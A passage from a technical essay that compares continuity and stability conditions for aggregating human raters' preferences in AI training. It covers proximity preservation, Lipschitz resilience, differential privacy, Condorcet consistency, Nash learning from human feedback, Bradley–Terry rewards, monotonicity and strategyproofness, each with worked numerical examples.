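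The exchange step comes from Eckert and Lane (2002), in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*. They objected to adding up distances across people, because this assumes that one can compare the size of Ann's change with Ben's. In their version, one change counts as larger than another if at least one person moves further and nobody moves less far. They still found, without assuming unanimity, that any anonymous rule that preserves proximity gives the same outcome for every profile.

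The proof depends on treating an exchange of rankings between raters as a large change. But a developer who keeps hiring new raters needs a distance that ignores names, and under such a distance an exchange changes nothing. Suppose the profile records only how many raters favour each answer, and the distance between two profiles is the number of raters who would have to switch answers to turn one into the other. The proportional policy then preserves proximity exactly, because the total variation distance between its outputs for the two profiles is always the number of switches divided by $n$.

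With two answers and at least four raters, a rule that always picks a single answer still cannot preserve proximity unless it ignores the raters. Suppose the outcome differs between $j$ votes for A and $j+1$ votes. A single switch changes the outcome from either of these profiles, so every profile two or more votes away from both must have an outcome that differs from both. This is impossible because there are only two outcomes. *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework* likewise reports that a version of the condition that respects anonymity conflicts with a very weak requirement about compensating for pivotal changes.

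With Baigent's original distance, giving up anonymity doesn't help either. Huang (2004), in *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, proved that with three or more raters, no rule preserves proximity if every possible collective preference is the outcome of some profile in which all raters agree. (Huang also noticed that Baigent's proof seems to have a gap when the number of raters is odd.) Even dictatorship fails, because the profile moves further when two other raters reverse their rankings than when the dictator does, but only the dictator's reversal changes the outcome.

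Huang concluded that the condition is too strict. It does not let a large change in preferences have little effect, although continuity allows this. Suppose two raters both have strength of preference 0, and the outcome is their mean. If they move to $0.5$ and $-0.5$, the mean stays at 0. If they instead make the smaller move to $0.1$ and $0.1$, the mean rises to $0.1$. The mean therefore fails the condition, even though it is about as smooth as a rule can be.

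Huang suggested a weaker condition that compares changes rater by rater. If every rater moves further from $P$ to $R$ than from $P$ to $Q$, the outcome should move at least as far in the first change as in the second. Huang considers this clearly rational, but closer to the Pareto condition than to continuity. It is a poor test of smoothness, because dictatorship passes it and the mean fails it. In the example just given, each rater moves by 0.5 in one case and by 0.1 in the other, but the mean moves less in the first case. With two answers and no strengths of preference, every rule passes, including majority rule. Each rater can only reverse or stay put, so everyone moves further in one change than in another only if everyone reverses in the first and nobody does in the second. The outcome then stays the same in the second change, so it moves at least as far in the first.

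A later, even stricter variant in *The proximity condition* (Duddy and Piggins, 2011) requires that when a profile moves closer to one person's view, the outcome must not move away from that view. The paper proves that, among rules that combine numerical scores and disregard their zero point and unit, only dictatorships meet this requirement.

### A cap on each rater's effect

A developer can also set a numerical limit. Allouah and colleagues, whose cap on individual influence came up earlier, call it Lipschitz resilience. Let $V_a(P)$ be the score that a rule gives to answer $a$, and let $P_{-i}$ be the profile without rater $i$. The rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if

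$$|V_a(P) - V_a(P_{-i})| \le L$$

for every profile, every rater and every answer. This is ordinary Lipschitz continuity if the distance between two profiles is the number of raters whose data differ, and the distance between two outcomes is the largest change in any one score.

For example, suppose every vote for an answer adds 0.01 to its score and every vote against it subtracts 0.01. Removing a rater moves the score by 0.01, so $L = 0.01$. Reversing a rater's vote moves it by 0.02, because this is the same as removing the vote and adding the opposite one. In general, reversing $k$ raters can move a score by up to $2kL$.

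The limit must hold for panels of every size, and small panels make this demanding. On a panel of 10,000, the share of raters who prefer A changes by at most 0.0001 when one of them leaves. But if only two people have judged a pair and they disagree, the share moves from one half to 0 or 1 when one leaves. The share is therefore not resilient for any $L$ below one half.

A small $L$ also conflicts with unanimity on small panels. Suppose the output is the probability of answer A, and all $m$ raters switch from A to B one at a time. Unanimity requires the probability to fall from 1 to 0, so $2mL$ must be at least 1. With $L = 0.001$, the rule can't respect unanimity on a panel of fewer than 500 raters. This is why Allouah and colleagues require a rule to recover a shared preference only once enough voters have taken part.

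The limit applies to each output separately, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If a model gives 1,000 answers with probability 0.001 each, it could drop half of them and double the probability of the rest. No single probability would change by more than 0.001, but the total variation distance would be 0.5.

Kehne and colleagues call a rule $L$-continuous if changing one voter's ballot shifts each candidate's chance of selection by at most $L$, and $\varepsilon$-TV-stable if the change shifts the whole distribution over committees by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation. Every $\varepsilon$-TV-stable rule is also $\varepsilon$-continuous, but an $L$-continuous rule may not be $L$-TV-stable. For example, suppose half of a model's replies are blunt and long and the other half are gentle and short. After retraining, half are blunt and short and half are gentle and long. Half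 the replies are still blunt and half are still long, so a developer who monitors each feature separately would see no change, even though the total variation distance is 1.

### The smallest possible step

Random dictatorship, the general form of the proportional policy, provides a baseline for total variation. The model's policy is the average of the raters' preferred policies, $\pi = \frac1n\sum_i \pi_i$. (The rule is best known for giving voters no reason to lie.)

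If a set $K$ of $k$ raters change their preferred policies, the model's policy moves by at most $k/n$. For any set $S$ of answers,

$$|\pi'(S) - \pi(S)| = \frac1n\Big|\sum_{i\in K}\big(\pi_i'(S) - \pi_i(S)\big)\Big| \le \frac{k}{n},$$

because the other raters' terms cancel and each remaining difference is at most 1 in size. The policy moves by exactly $k/n$ if the $k$ raters all go from always wanting A to always wanting B. One can also imagine drawing the same rater at random before and after the change. The two replies need differ only if the draw falls on one of the $k$.

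The earlier lower bound on the Lipschitz constant implies that no unanimous rule can keep every single-rater step below $1/n$. In *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, Vadhan (2017) adds up single steps in a similar way to show that a procedure with steps of at most $1/(2n)$ would give an answer independent of the data half the time.

Rules for choosing a committee must allow larger steps. Suppose $n$ voters elect a committee of $s$ members, and the rule guarantees that every group of at least $n/s$ voters who all approve the same candidate includes someone who approves a committee member. Kehne and colleagues proved that under any such rule, one voter can sometimes change a candidate's chance of selection by an amount of order $s/n$.

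Randomising doesn't guarantee small steps. In one of their examples, the voters form equal blocs, one for each seat, and each bloc approves only its own candidate. The rule picks at random from all committees that meet a standard of proportional representation. With 5 seats and 20 candidates, only the committee of the blocs' five candidates qualifies. If one voter withdraws approval from their bloc's candidate, the bloc is too small to claim a seat, and 16 committees qualify. The candidate's chance of selection falls from 1 to 1/16.

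### Limiting ratios instead of differences

Differential privacy, mentioned earlier as a standard for protecting raters' data, can also serve as a limit on steps. A randomised rule $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any profiles $P$ and $P'$ that differ in one rater's data and any set $T$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(P)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(P')\in T].$$

This version, which Vadhan uses, lets a rater change their data. The earlier version covers only adding or removing a rater, so a reversal counts as two changes and the bound becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$. Under Vadhan's version, when $k$ raters change their data one after another, the factors multiply, so together they can change any probability by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

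Differential privacy gives much better protection than total variation for rare outcomes. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in a million times. Under a rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, one rater who changes their data can raise the probability to at most 1.01 in a million, and 100 raters can raise it to at most about 2.7 in a million. A total variation limit of 0.0001 per rater would let 100 raters raise it to about 1 in 100.

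But no differentially private rule can be exactly unanimous, if unanimity means that the model always gives the answer every rater wants. When all raters want A, the probability of B must be zero. Each rater who switches to B can only multiply that probability by a limited factor, so it would still be zero when all raters want B. A private rule must therefore always keep a small chance of every answer it could ever give.

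Random dictatorship isn't private for the same reason. When the first rater switches to B, the probability of B rises from 0 to $1/n$, an infinite ratio. Vadhan explains why a small total variation distance doesn't protect privacy using an almost identical procedure, which outputs a random person's data half the time. The common compromise, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, adds a small number $\delta$ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Random dictatorship satisfies it with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$, but Vadhan requires $\delta$ to be far smaller than $1/n$.

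A rule without randomness can be differentially private only if its outcome never changes, but it can easily be Lipschitz resilient. Tournesol, a platform where users compare YouTube videos, has scored videos with resilient methods since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) points out that Tournesol's displayed scores are not differentially private.

Privacy has a practical advantage over a cap on scores, because it still holds after later processing. If a developer adds suitable noise to the scores and then always uses the highest-scoring answer, the choice of answer is still private. If the scores are resilient but have no added noise, picking the highest-scoring answer brings back the jump.

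*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes the purpose of differential privacy as learning about a population while learning nothing about any individual, which is why the limit on groups is so loose. Vadhan gives 0.1 as a typical $\varepsilon$. At that value, 100 raters changing their minds can multiply a probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

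### The continuity axiom for scoring rules

The continuity axiom of voting theory, under which a negligibly small group can at most break a tie, is a different demand, because it puts no limit on steps. It comes from Smith (1973) and Young (1975). Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two groups of ballots, let $n\alpha$ stand for $n$ copies of the first group, and let $F$ give the set of winners, with more than one if there is a tie. The axiom requires that for some number $N$,

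$$F(n\alpha + \beta) \subseteq F(\alpha) \quad\text{for all } n > N.$$

Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, renamed it the overwhelming-majority axiom to make its motivation clearer.

For example, let $\alpha$ contain 501 votes for A and 499 for B, and let $\beta$ contain 1,000 votes for B. Each copy of $\alpha$ gives A a lead of 2 votes, so under majority rule A wins once there are more than 500 copies, which is over half a million ballots. The axiom is satisfied, and would be even if A needed a billion copies. The older name makes some sense, because as $n$ grows, the shares of the vote in $n\alpha+\beta$ approach those in $\alpha$.

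Scoring rules are the only voting rules that satisfy this axiom and two others. Under a scoring rule, each ballot gives points to the candidates and the highest total wins. One of the other axioms requires the rule to treat all candidates alike. The other, reinforcement, requires that if two districts have some winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the districts merge. Smith and Young proved the result for ballots that rank the candidates, and Myerson extended it to any finite set of possible ballots. The outcome of a scoring rule jumps whenever the leading candidate changes, so the axiom helps to characterise rules with the kind of jumps a developer may want to avoid.

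The proportional policy violates the axiom if every answer with a positive probability counts as a winner. Let $\alpha$ be one vote for A and $\beta$ one vote for B. With $n$ copies of $\alpha$ and one of $\beta$, B has probability $1/(n+1)$, so it is still a winner however large $n$ is.

### When 100 of 10,000 raters reverse

Suppose 10,000 raters choose between two answers, and 1 per cent of them switch from A to B. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of A that each definition permits, for three values of the limit per rater. Here, Lipschitz resilience applies directly to the probability of A.

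| Definition | Limit 0.0001 | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz resilience ($L$) | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total variation stability | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Differential privacy ($\varepsilon$) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

If 100 of 10,000 raters switch away from A, random dictatorship always lowers A's probability by exactly 0.01. The Smith–Young axiom permits a fall of 1, which happens under majority rule if support for A drops from 5,050 raters to 4,950. Proximity preservation, with a distance that ignores raters' names, sets no numerical limit. It requires only that a switch by 100 raters move the outcome no further than a switch by 101 would.

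The entries for differential privacy are close to $1 - e^{-100\varepsilon/2}$, because each switch can change the smaller of the two probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Majority rule with Laplace noise of scale $1/\varepsilon$ added to A's vote count reaches this limit. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives A 70 per cent of the time at 5,050 votes and 30 per cent at 4,950. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probability of A falls by 0.99 between the same two counts.

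A smaller $\varepsilon$ soon stops the model from following its raters at all. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, even if all 10,000 raters switched from A to B, the probability of A could fall by only 0.39. A total variation limit of 0.0001 per rater is just large enough for the model to follow them completely.

These figures are worst cases, and different rules reach them at different levels of support. When support for A falls from 9,000 raters to 8,900, the noisy majority rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ hardly moves, while the proportional policy still moves by 0.01. A developer who tested both rules only on questions with a clear majority would find the noisy majority rule smoother, although near an even split it can move 39 times as far as the proportional policy.

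## Which other voting axioms conflict with continuity?

Continuity conflicts most directly with majority rule. Other axioms are easier to combine with continuity, and monotonicity and strategyproofness even imply it if the rule meets some further conditions.

### Following the majority

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. With two answers, such as blunt feedback (A) and gentle feedback (B), the rule must follow the majority, so the policy jumps at an even split. Randomising at a tie can halve the jump but not remove it. With 100 raters, the probability of A can go from 1 to one half to 0 as the votes go from 51–49 to 50–50 to 49–51, so the largest step is one half. With 101 raters, a tie is impossible, and a single rater who changes the vote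 from 51–50 to 50–51 moves the probability of A from 1 to 0. Adding more answers doesn't remove the problem, since all the raters may rank them below A and B.

Condorcet-consistent rules can still satisfy the continuity axiom of voting theory, under which a negligibly small group can at most break a tie. Brandl and Brandt show that the two axioms together require a rule to allow both A and B as winners when they tie. Suppose one voter who ranks A first joins many copies of the tied profile. A now wins outright, so by continuity A must already have been among the winners at the tie. The same argument applies to B. The outcome still jumps just as far when the tie breaks. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) proves that the maximin rule, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, is continuous in this sense. Every rule that narrows down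 maximin's ties fails the axiom.

A developer could instead weaken the majority requirement. Dai and Fleisig restate Condorcet consistency for reward models so that if raters on average value one answer above another by more than some margin, the learned scores should also differ by more than that margin. Averaging the raters' rewards satisfies this and is continuous, but it can go against the majority. If 51 raters prefer A by 0.1 and 50 prefer B by 1, the average favours B by about 0.44.

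The conflict also depends on raters changing sides outright. Suppose feedback can have any degree of bluntness between $-1$ and $+1$, and each rater prefers degrees closer to their favourite. With an odd number of raters, the median favourite is the Condorcet winner, because the median rater and everyone to one side prefer it to any option on the other side, and together they form a majority. Choosing the median therefore follows majorities and is still continuous in the classical sense, although, as before, one outright reversal can flip the result.

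### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

With three or more answers there may be no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Maximal lotteries extend the idea to this case by randomising. Let $M(x,y)$ be the number of raters who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $q$ over answers is maximal if

$$\sum_x q(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every answer } y,$$

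so that no single answer beats it on average. Brandl and colleagues describe such lotteries as probabilistic Condorcet winners and note that linear programming finds them efficiently. Kreweras first considered them in 1965, and Fishburn proposed them independently in 1984.

If a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1, so with two answers the rule is majority rule again. In a cycle, let $m_{AB}$, $m_{BC}$ and $m_{CA}$ be the three winning margins. Solving the inequalities gives

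$$q(A) = \frac{m_{BC}}{m}, \quad q(B) = \frac{m_{CA}}{m}, \quad q(C) = \frac{m_{AB}}{m}, \qquad m = m_{AB}+m_{BC}+m_{CA}.$$

These probabilities change smoothly as long as the cycle lasts, but they jump when it breaks. Let C be mixed feedback, and suppose 25 raters rank the answers A, B, C, 50 rank them B, C, A, and 26 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 1, B beats C by 49, and C beats A by 51, so the model gives A 48.5 per cent of the time, B 50.5 per cent and C 1 per cent. If one rater swaps their two least favourite answers, changing C, A, B to C, B, A, then B beats both other answers and gets probability 1, which moves the policy by 0.495.

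Adding an answer can change the probabilities as much as raters changing their minds can. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has probability 0. Adding a third option creates a majority cycle, and all three then get probability 1/3. Under random dictatorship, a new answer cannot raise the probability of an existing one.

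These lotteries matter for AI because one training method produces them. Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward model with a preference model $P(y,y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers $y$ to $y'$. It looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) points out that this policy is a maximal lottery, since $2P-1$ is the matrix of margins divided by the number of raters. Without regularisation, Nash learning therefore has the same jumps.

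In practice the method includes a KL penalty. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduces the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate near the reference policy, and because developers may want to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the resulting two-player game as

$$V_\beta(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \pi_1^{\top} P\,\pi_2 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

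which has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium, $\pi^*(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(P\pi^*)(y)/\beta}$. For two answers, the exponents differ by $(p-\tfrac12)/\beta$ whatever $\pi^*$ is, so with a uniform reference

$$\pi^*(A) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{p-\frac12}{\beta}\right).$$

The penalty turns the jump into a slope of $1/(4\beta)$ at an even split. When A's support falls from 51 to 50 of 101 raters, its probability falls by 0.025 if $\beta$ is 0.1, by 0.24 if it is 0.01, and by 0.99 if it is 0.001.

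A similar bound holds for any number of answers. Suppose no entry of $P$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $d$ be the difference between the old and new equilibrium policies, and let $\|d\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute changes in probability. When we add the two equilibrium conditions, the terms $d^{\top}Pd$ vanish because $P(y,y') + P(y',y) = 1$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by KL divergence, then gives $\beta\|d\|_1^2 \le \varepsilon\|d\|_1$, so the policy moves by at most $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ in total variation. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rater who broke the cycle above could move the policy by at most 0.05.

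The regularised method is no longer Condorcet-consistent. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that 51 of 101 raters prefer gets a probability of only 51 per cent. Even an answer that every rater prefers gets only 99.3 per cent, and this falls to 62 per cent with $\beta = 1$.

### Bradley–Terry rewards and the Borda count

The usual reward model gives up the majority winner in a different way. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often and the model can give each answer any reward. Let $w_{ab}$ be the share who prefer $a$ to $b$. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

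$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b\ne a} w_{ab}.$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s Borda score divided by the number of raters, since each rater gives an answer one point for every answer placed below it. The left-hand side is larger for answers with larger rewards, so the fitted rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count. Hollender and Kraiczy trace this result to a 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues and, for RLHF, to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

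A majority's favourite can lose under this rule. Suppose 51 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 50 rank them B, C, A. A is the first choice of a majority and therefore the Condorcet winner, but the Borda scores are 102 for A, 151 for B and 50 for C. The fitted rewards are about 0, 0.73 and $-0.78$. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the policy gives A 28 per cent of the time, B 59 per cent and C 13 per cent. Whether this is unfair to the majority depends on how the raters feel about the answers. All of them rank B first or second, while 50 rank A last.

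If one of the 51 switches to the other camp, B becomes the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent policy goes from always A to always B. The Bradley-Terry policy moves by about 0.009. Its scores change gradually because they minimise a smooth, strictly convex loss. (Always using the top-scoring answer would bring back a jump, here where two Borda scores cross.)

Cycles don't produce jumps in the fitted scores either. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider a cycle of three answers, each of which beats the next by two to one. The observed log-odds add up to $3\log 2$ around the cycle, but the differences between any three rewards add up to 0, so no reward model fits all three comparisons. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward. They also prove that a model with a more detailed representation of answers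 loses less information but can encounter more cycles, which add to its error. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Dong and colleagues also cite a result that RLHF is Condorcet-consistent if each pair has a single label. In the equation above, if $w_{ab}$ is always 0 or 1, the right-hand side counts the pairs that an answer wins. A Condorcet winner therefore comes first if the labels record the majority's choices. If the label comes from one randomly chosen rater instead, it disagrees with a narrow majority nearly half the time.

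### Linear rewards and attempts to repair them

Real reward models can't score every answer independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest restriction, in which each answer has a feature vector $x$ and a reward $\theta\cdot x$, where the vector $\theta$ is fitted. They considered two axioms, Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Pareto optimality is the Pareto condition from earlier, applied to rewards. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and some $\theta$ can produce it.

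Ge and colleagues proved that training on a convex loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even when developers have every rater's complete ranking.

Their counterexample, as Hollender and Kraiczy retell it, starts with answers at $(2,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$. Two thirds of raters have weights $(1,1)$ and rank the answers in that order. The rest have weights $(-1,0)$ and rank them in reverse. The fitted vector is about $(0.47, 0)$. Adding a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of the third at $(-0.01, 0.02)$, barely changes the fit, because the disputed comparisons involve much larger differences in features. Every rater values the third answer's copy 0.01 above the original, but the fitted vector gives the copy a slightly negative reward, so it ranks below the original.

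One way to achieve pairwise majority consistency is to fit the rewards to majority labels, which flip when support crosses 50%. Ge and colleagues proved that this works, but also that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choices violates Pareto optimality.

The paper proposes a method called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds on the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes. The method gives first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that some $\theta$ can rank first, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. At each step it considers only rankings that respect unanimous preferences, and it satisfies both axioms. It also always puts an answer first if most raters do, and its top answer stays first if a rater moves that answer up in their ranking.

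This method isn't continuous. Suppose 51 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 50 rank them C, B, A. If one of the 51 switches sides, the entire ranking reverses. To find a suitable $\theta$, Ge and colleagues solve inequalities that put neighbouring answers in the ranking at least 1 apart in reward. With only two answers, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, a reversal therefore takes the probability of A from at least 73 per cent to at most 27 per cent.

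Choosing different rewards could not remove the jump. Suppose a share $p$ of raters rank the answers C, A, B, the rest rank them A, B, C, and the rewards change continuously with $p$.

1. When $p$ is above one half, pairwise majority consistency requires $r(C) > r(A) > r(B)$.
2. When $p$ is below one half, it requires $r(A) > r(B) > r(C)$.
3. At exactly one half, continuity gives $r(C) \ge r(A) \ge r(B) \ge r(C)$, so all three rewards are equal.
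4. But every rater prefers A to B, so Pareto optimality requires $r(A) > r(B)$.

No continuous reward rule can satisfy both axioms on three answers if the model can represent both rankings. For example, a panel of 101 raters may all prefer A to B but split 51 to 50 between the two rankings. If one rater can move each reward by at most 0.001, A's lead over B must then be less than 0.002.

Pairwise majority consistency alone is compatible with continuous rewards, because it restricts only their order. When a majority ranking exists, a rule could space the rewards evenly in that order, with gaps equal to the narrowest majority margin. Otherwise, it could make all the rewards equal. The rewards would then change continuously, because the gaps shrink to zero before the order changes.

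Hollender and Kraiczy tried to recover Pareto optimality while keeping ordinary training on a loss. They had in mind systems in which written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, replace raters. They proved that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

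Changing the data works better. They returned to linear rewards and assumed that the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Under these conditions, training satisfies Pareto optimality. For the Bradley-Terry loss there is a short explanation. Let $v_i$ be rater $i$'s direction, as an arrow of length 1, and $p_i$ that rater's weight. Setting the gradient to zero gives

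$$G(\theta) = c\sum_i p_i v_i,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G(\theta)$ points in the same direction as $\theta$ and grows with it. The fitted vector thus points along the sum of the raters' arrows. If every rater favours some change in an answer, so does the sum.

This repair keeps continuity because it doesn't rescale the sum of arrows to length 1, the step that caused the jumps on Chichilnisky's circle. When two equal camps are exactly opposed, $\theta$ passes through zero and all rewards are equal. If 51 raters point to 0 degrees and 50 to 90 degrees, the fit points to 44.4 degrees. If one rater then switches from 0 to 90, it points to 45.6. Pairwise majority consistency over all directions would require the fit to turn from 0 to 90 degrees after that switch. Hollender and Kraiczy call this consistency "a discontinuous requirement" in this setting and suggest that developers may often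 prefer to interpolate.

Uniform data are hard to obtain. A developer can normalise each difference vector to the same length, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting or new comparisons. If the lengths vary, Pareto optimality can fail even when the directions are uniform.

### Monotonicity

A rule is monotone if an answer never does worse because a rater ranks it higher. Majority rule and maximal lotteries both jump, but only majority rule is monotone. In the cycle formula, a larger margin for A over B increases the total $m$ and so lowers A's probability. If all three margins are 10, each answer has probability one third. If a rater who ranks the answers C, B, A then moves A above B, A's probability falls to 31 per cent and C's rises to 37.5 per cent.

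Smooth rules can also violate monotonicity. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with linear rewards in which $a$ has features $(1,0)$ and $b$ has $(2,0)$. Training on a rater's preference for $a$ over $b$ lowers the weight on the first feature, which lowers the rewards of both. An answer with features $(0,1)$ keeps its reward, so $a$ falls relative to it.

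Bareilles and colleagues proved that a weaker property survives in a broad class of methods that includes DPO. Suppose training has reached a strict minimum of a smooth loss, and add a comparison in which $y$ beats $z$, with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$. If $s$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $z$, the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\Delta s \approx \varepsilon\,\sigma(-s)\;\nabla s^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla s,$$

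where $\nabla s$ is the gradient of $s$ with respect to the model's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since $H$ is positive definite, $\Delta s$ can't be negative. They call this local pairwise monotonicity. The proof relies on the implicit function theorem, which also shows that the minimum moves smoothly with $\varepsilon$, so these methods have both properties near such a minimum.

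But the result concerns only the gap between two answers. If the probability of $y$ falls from 20 to 15 per cent while that of $z$ falls from 20 to 10, the new comparison has raised $y$ relative to $z$, but some third answer has gained the most. In experiments with six Llama models, Bareilles and colleagues found that a training step could lower the score of the answer the rater had chosen. Full monotonicity holds when every answer has its own free reward. Fageot and colleagues extended this result to some models that generalise, such as those that add a score for each answer's category to a score for the answer itself, but found that most embeddings do not guarantee it.

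For some randomised rules, monotonicity does imply continuity. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) studies how to divide seats among parties when exact shares are fractional. A lottery chooses $k$ parties to receive one extra seat each, and each party $i$ must be chosen with exactly its target probability $p_i$. Natural lotteries can help the side that loses votes. In the paper's example, 60 voters leave a left-wing party for right-wing ones, and the chance of a left-wing majority rises from 0 to 10 per cent.

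Selection monotonicity excludes such cases. If the targets of all parties in a set $T$ rise or stay the same and no other party's target rises, the lottery must not become less likely to select exactly $T$. Correa and colleagues proved that every lottery with this property satisfies

$$|\Pr{}'[T] - \Pr[T]| \le \sum_i |p_i' - p_i|.$$

The main idea is to move a small amount $\delta$ from party 2's target to party 1's. Party 1's total chance must then rise by exactly $\delta$. No set that contains party 1 but not party 2 may become less likely, so large gains for some of these sets can't offset losses for others. This limits every set's change to $2\delta$. If a product shows users two of four possible answers, moving 0.01 from one answer's target to another's therefore changes the chance of any pair by at most 0.02.

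Majority rule isn't subject to this theorem because its probabilities needn't match the raters' shares. Continuity doesn't guarantee selection monotonicity either. All the lotteries that Correa and colleagues discuss are continuous, but of the four they examine, only the one that the statistician Sampford devised in 1967 is selection monotone.

### Taking part

A rater should not get a better result by withholding their judgments. Voting theorists call violations no-show paradoxes. Fageot and colleagues' linear example contains one, because the rater lowers $a$'s score by reporting a preference for $a$.

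On Chichilnisky's spheres, continuity makes such paradoxes unavoidable. In *Topological Aggregation, the Twin Paradox and the No Show Paradox*, Chèze (2018) proves that no family of continuous rules on a sphere meets the following requirement. When a rater joins, the outcome must move closer to that rater's preference, unless it already matches. Chèze proves the same for a twin condition on panels of three or more, which requires the outcome to move closer to a rater's preference when another rater adopts it. Neither proof assumes anonymity or unanimity.

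The twin proof adds a short step to the counting argument for Chichilnisky's theorem. Let raters $i$ and $j$ both hold preference $x$ while the others stay fixed. The outcome can't be the exact opposite of $x$, because it would have had to be even further from $x$ before $j$ adopted $x$, and no outcome is further away than the opposite. So when $i$ and $j$ turn together through a full circle, the outcome also goes round exactly once, which means their degrees satisfy $d_i + d_j = 1$. With three raters this holds for every pair, so each degree would have to be one half, which is impossible because degrees are whole numbers.

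The participation requirement is easy to meet when the space has no hole. If a rater with strength of preference $x$ joins $n$ others whose mean is $\mu$, the mean moves towards $x$ by $(x-\mu)/(n+1)$. The twin condition is too strict even in a space with no hole. If three raters have strengths 0, $-0.5$ and 1, and the second changes to match the first, the mean moves from 0.17 to 0.33, further from 0.

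Condorcet consistency causes no-show paradoxes of its own. Chèze recounts Hervé Moulin's 1988 proof that every Condorcet-consistent rule with a single winner has them if there are at least 4 candidates and 25 voters. Later work lowered the number of voters to 12 and found a rule that avoids the paradox with 11. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* proves that, with three candidates, maximin avoids the paradox for voters who judge a tie by the best of the tied candidates. Maximin is the only Condorcet-consistent rule that does this while also satisfying the voting theorists' continuity axiom and depending only on the proportions of voters with each preference.

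### Honest reporting

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. With two answers, majority rule is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the answer the rater likes less. The Borda count isn't, as Fang's example of a false ranking showed. Large groups can exploit it too. When 51 raters rank the answers A, B, C and 50 rank them B, C, A, the 51 can report A, C, B instead. The scores become 102 for A, 100 for B and 101 for C, so A wins instead of B.

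Allan Gibbard determined in 1977 which randomised rules are strategyproof when raters may hold any strict ranking and care about expected utility. Each is a lottery over rules that depend on only one rater's ranking and rules that can produce only two of the answers. If there are at least three answers, and the rule must choose an answer whenever every rater ranks it first, only random dictatorship remains, in which a rater drawn at random decides the result. A rater's report matters only if they are drawn, and they then get their favourite by reporting truthfully.

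If the rule must also be anonymous, every rater has the same chance of selection. As shown earlier, the steps in this version are as small as unanimity allows, so here strategyproofness leads to smoothness. This result depends on unanimity. A rule that draws two of three answers at random and holds a majority vote between them is strategyproof, but it jumps by one third when a majority changes. It violates unanimity because it picks a unanimous favourite only two thirds of the time.

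Dai and Fleisig consider strategyproofness less pressing for reward models because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a set of scores. That seems right for paid raters with no stake in the result, but less so for users who rate answers to influence a model. Some training algorithms are designed to be strategyproof. Random dictatorship is hard to apply because the developer would need to know each rater's favourite among all possible answers, and raters compare only a few.

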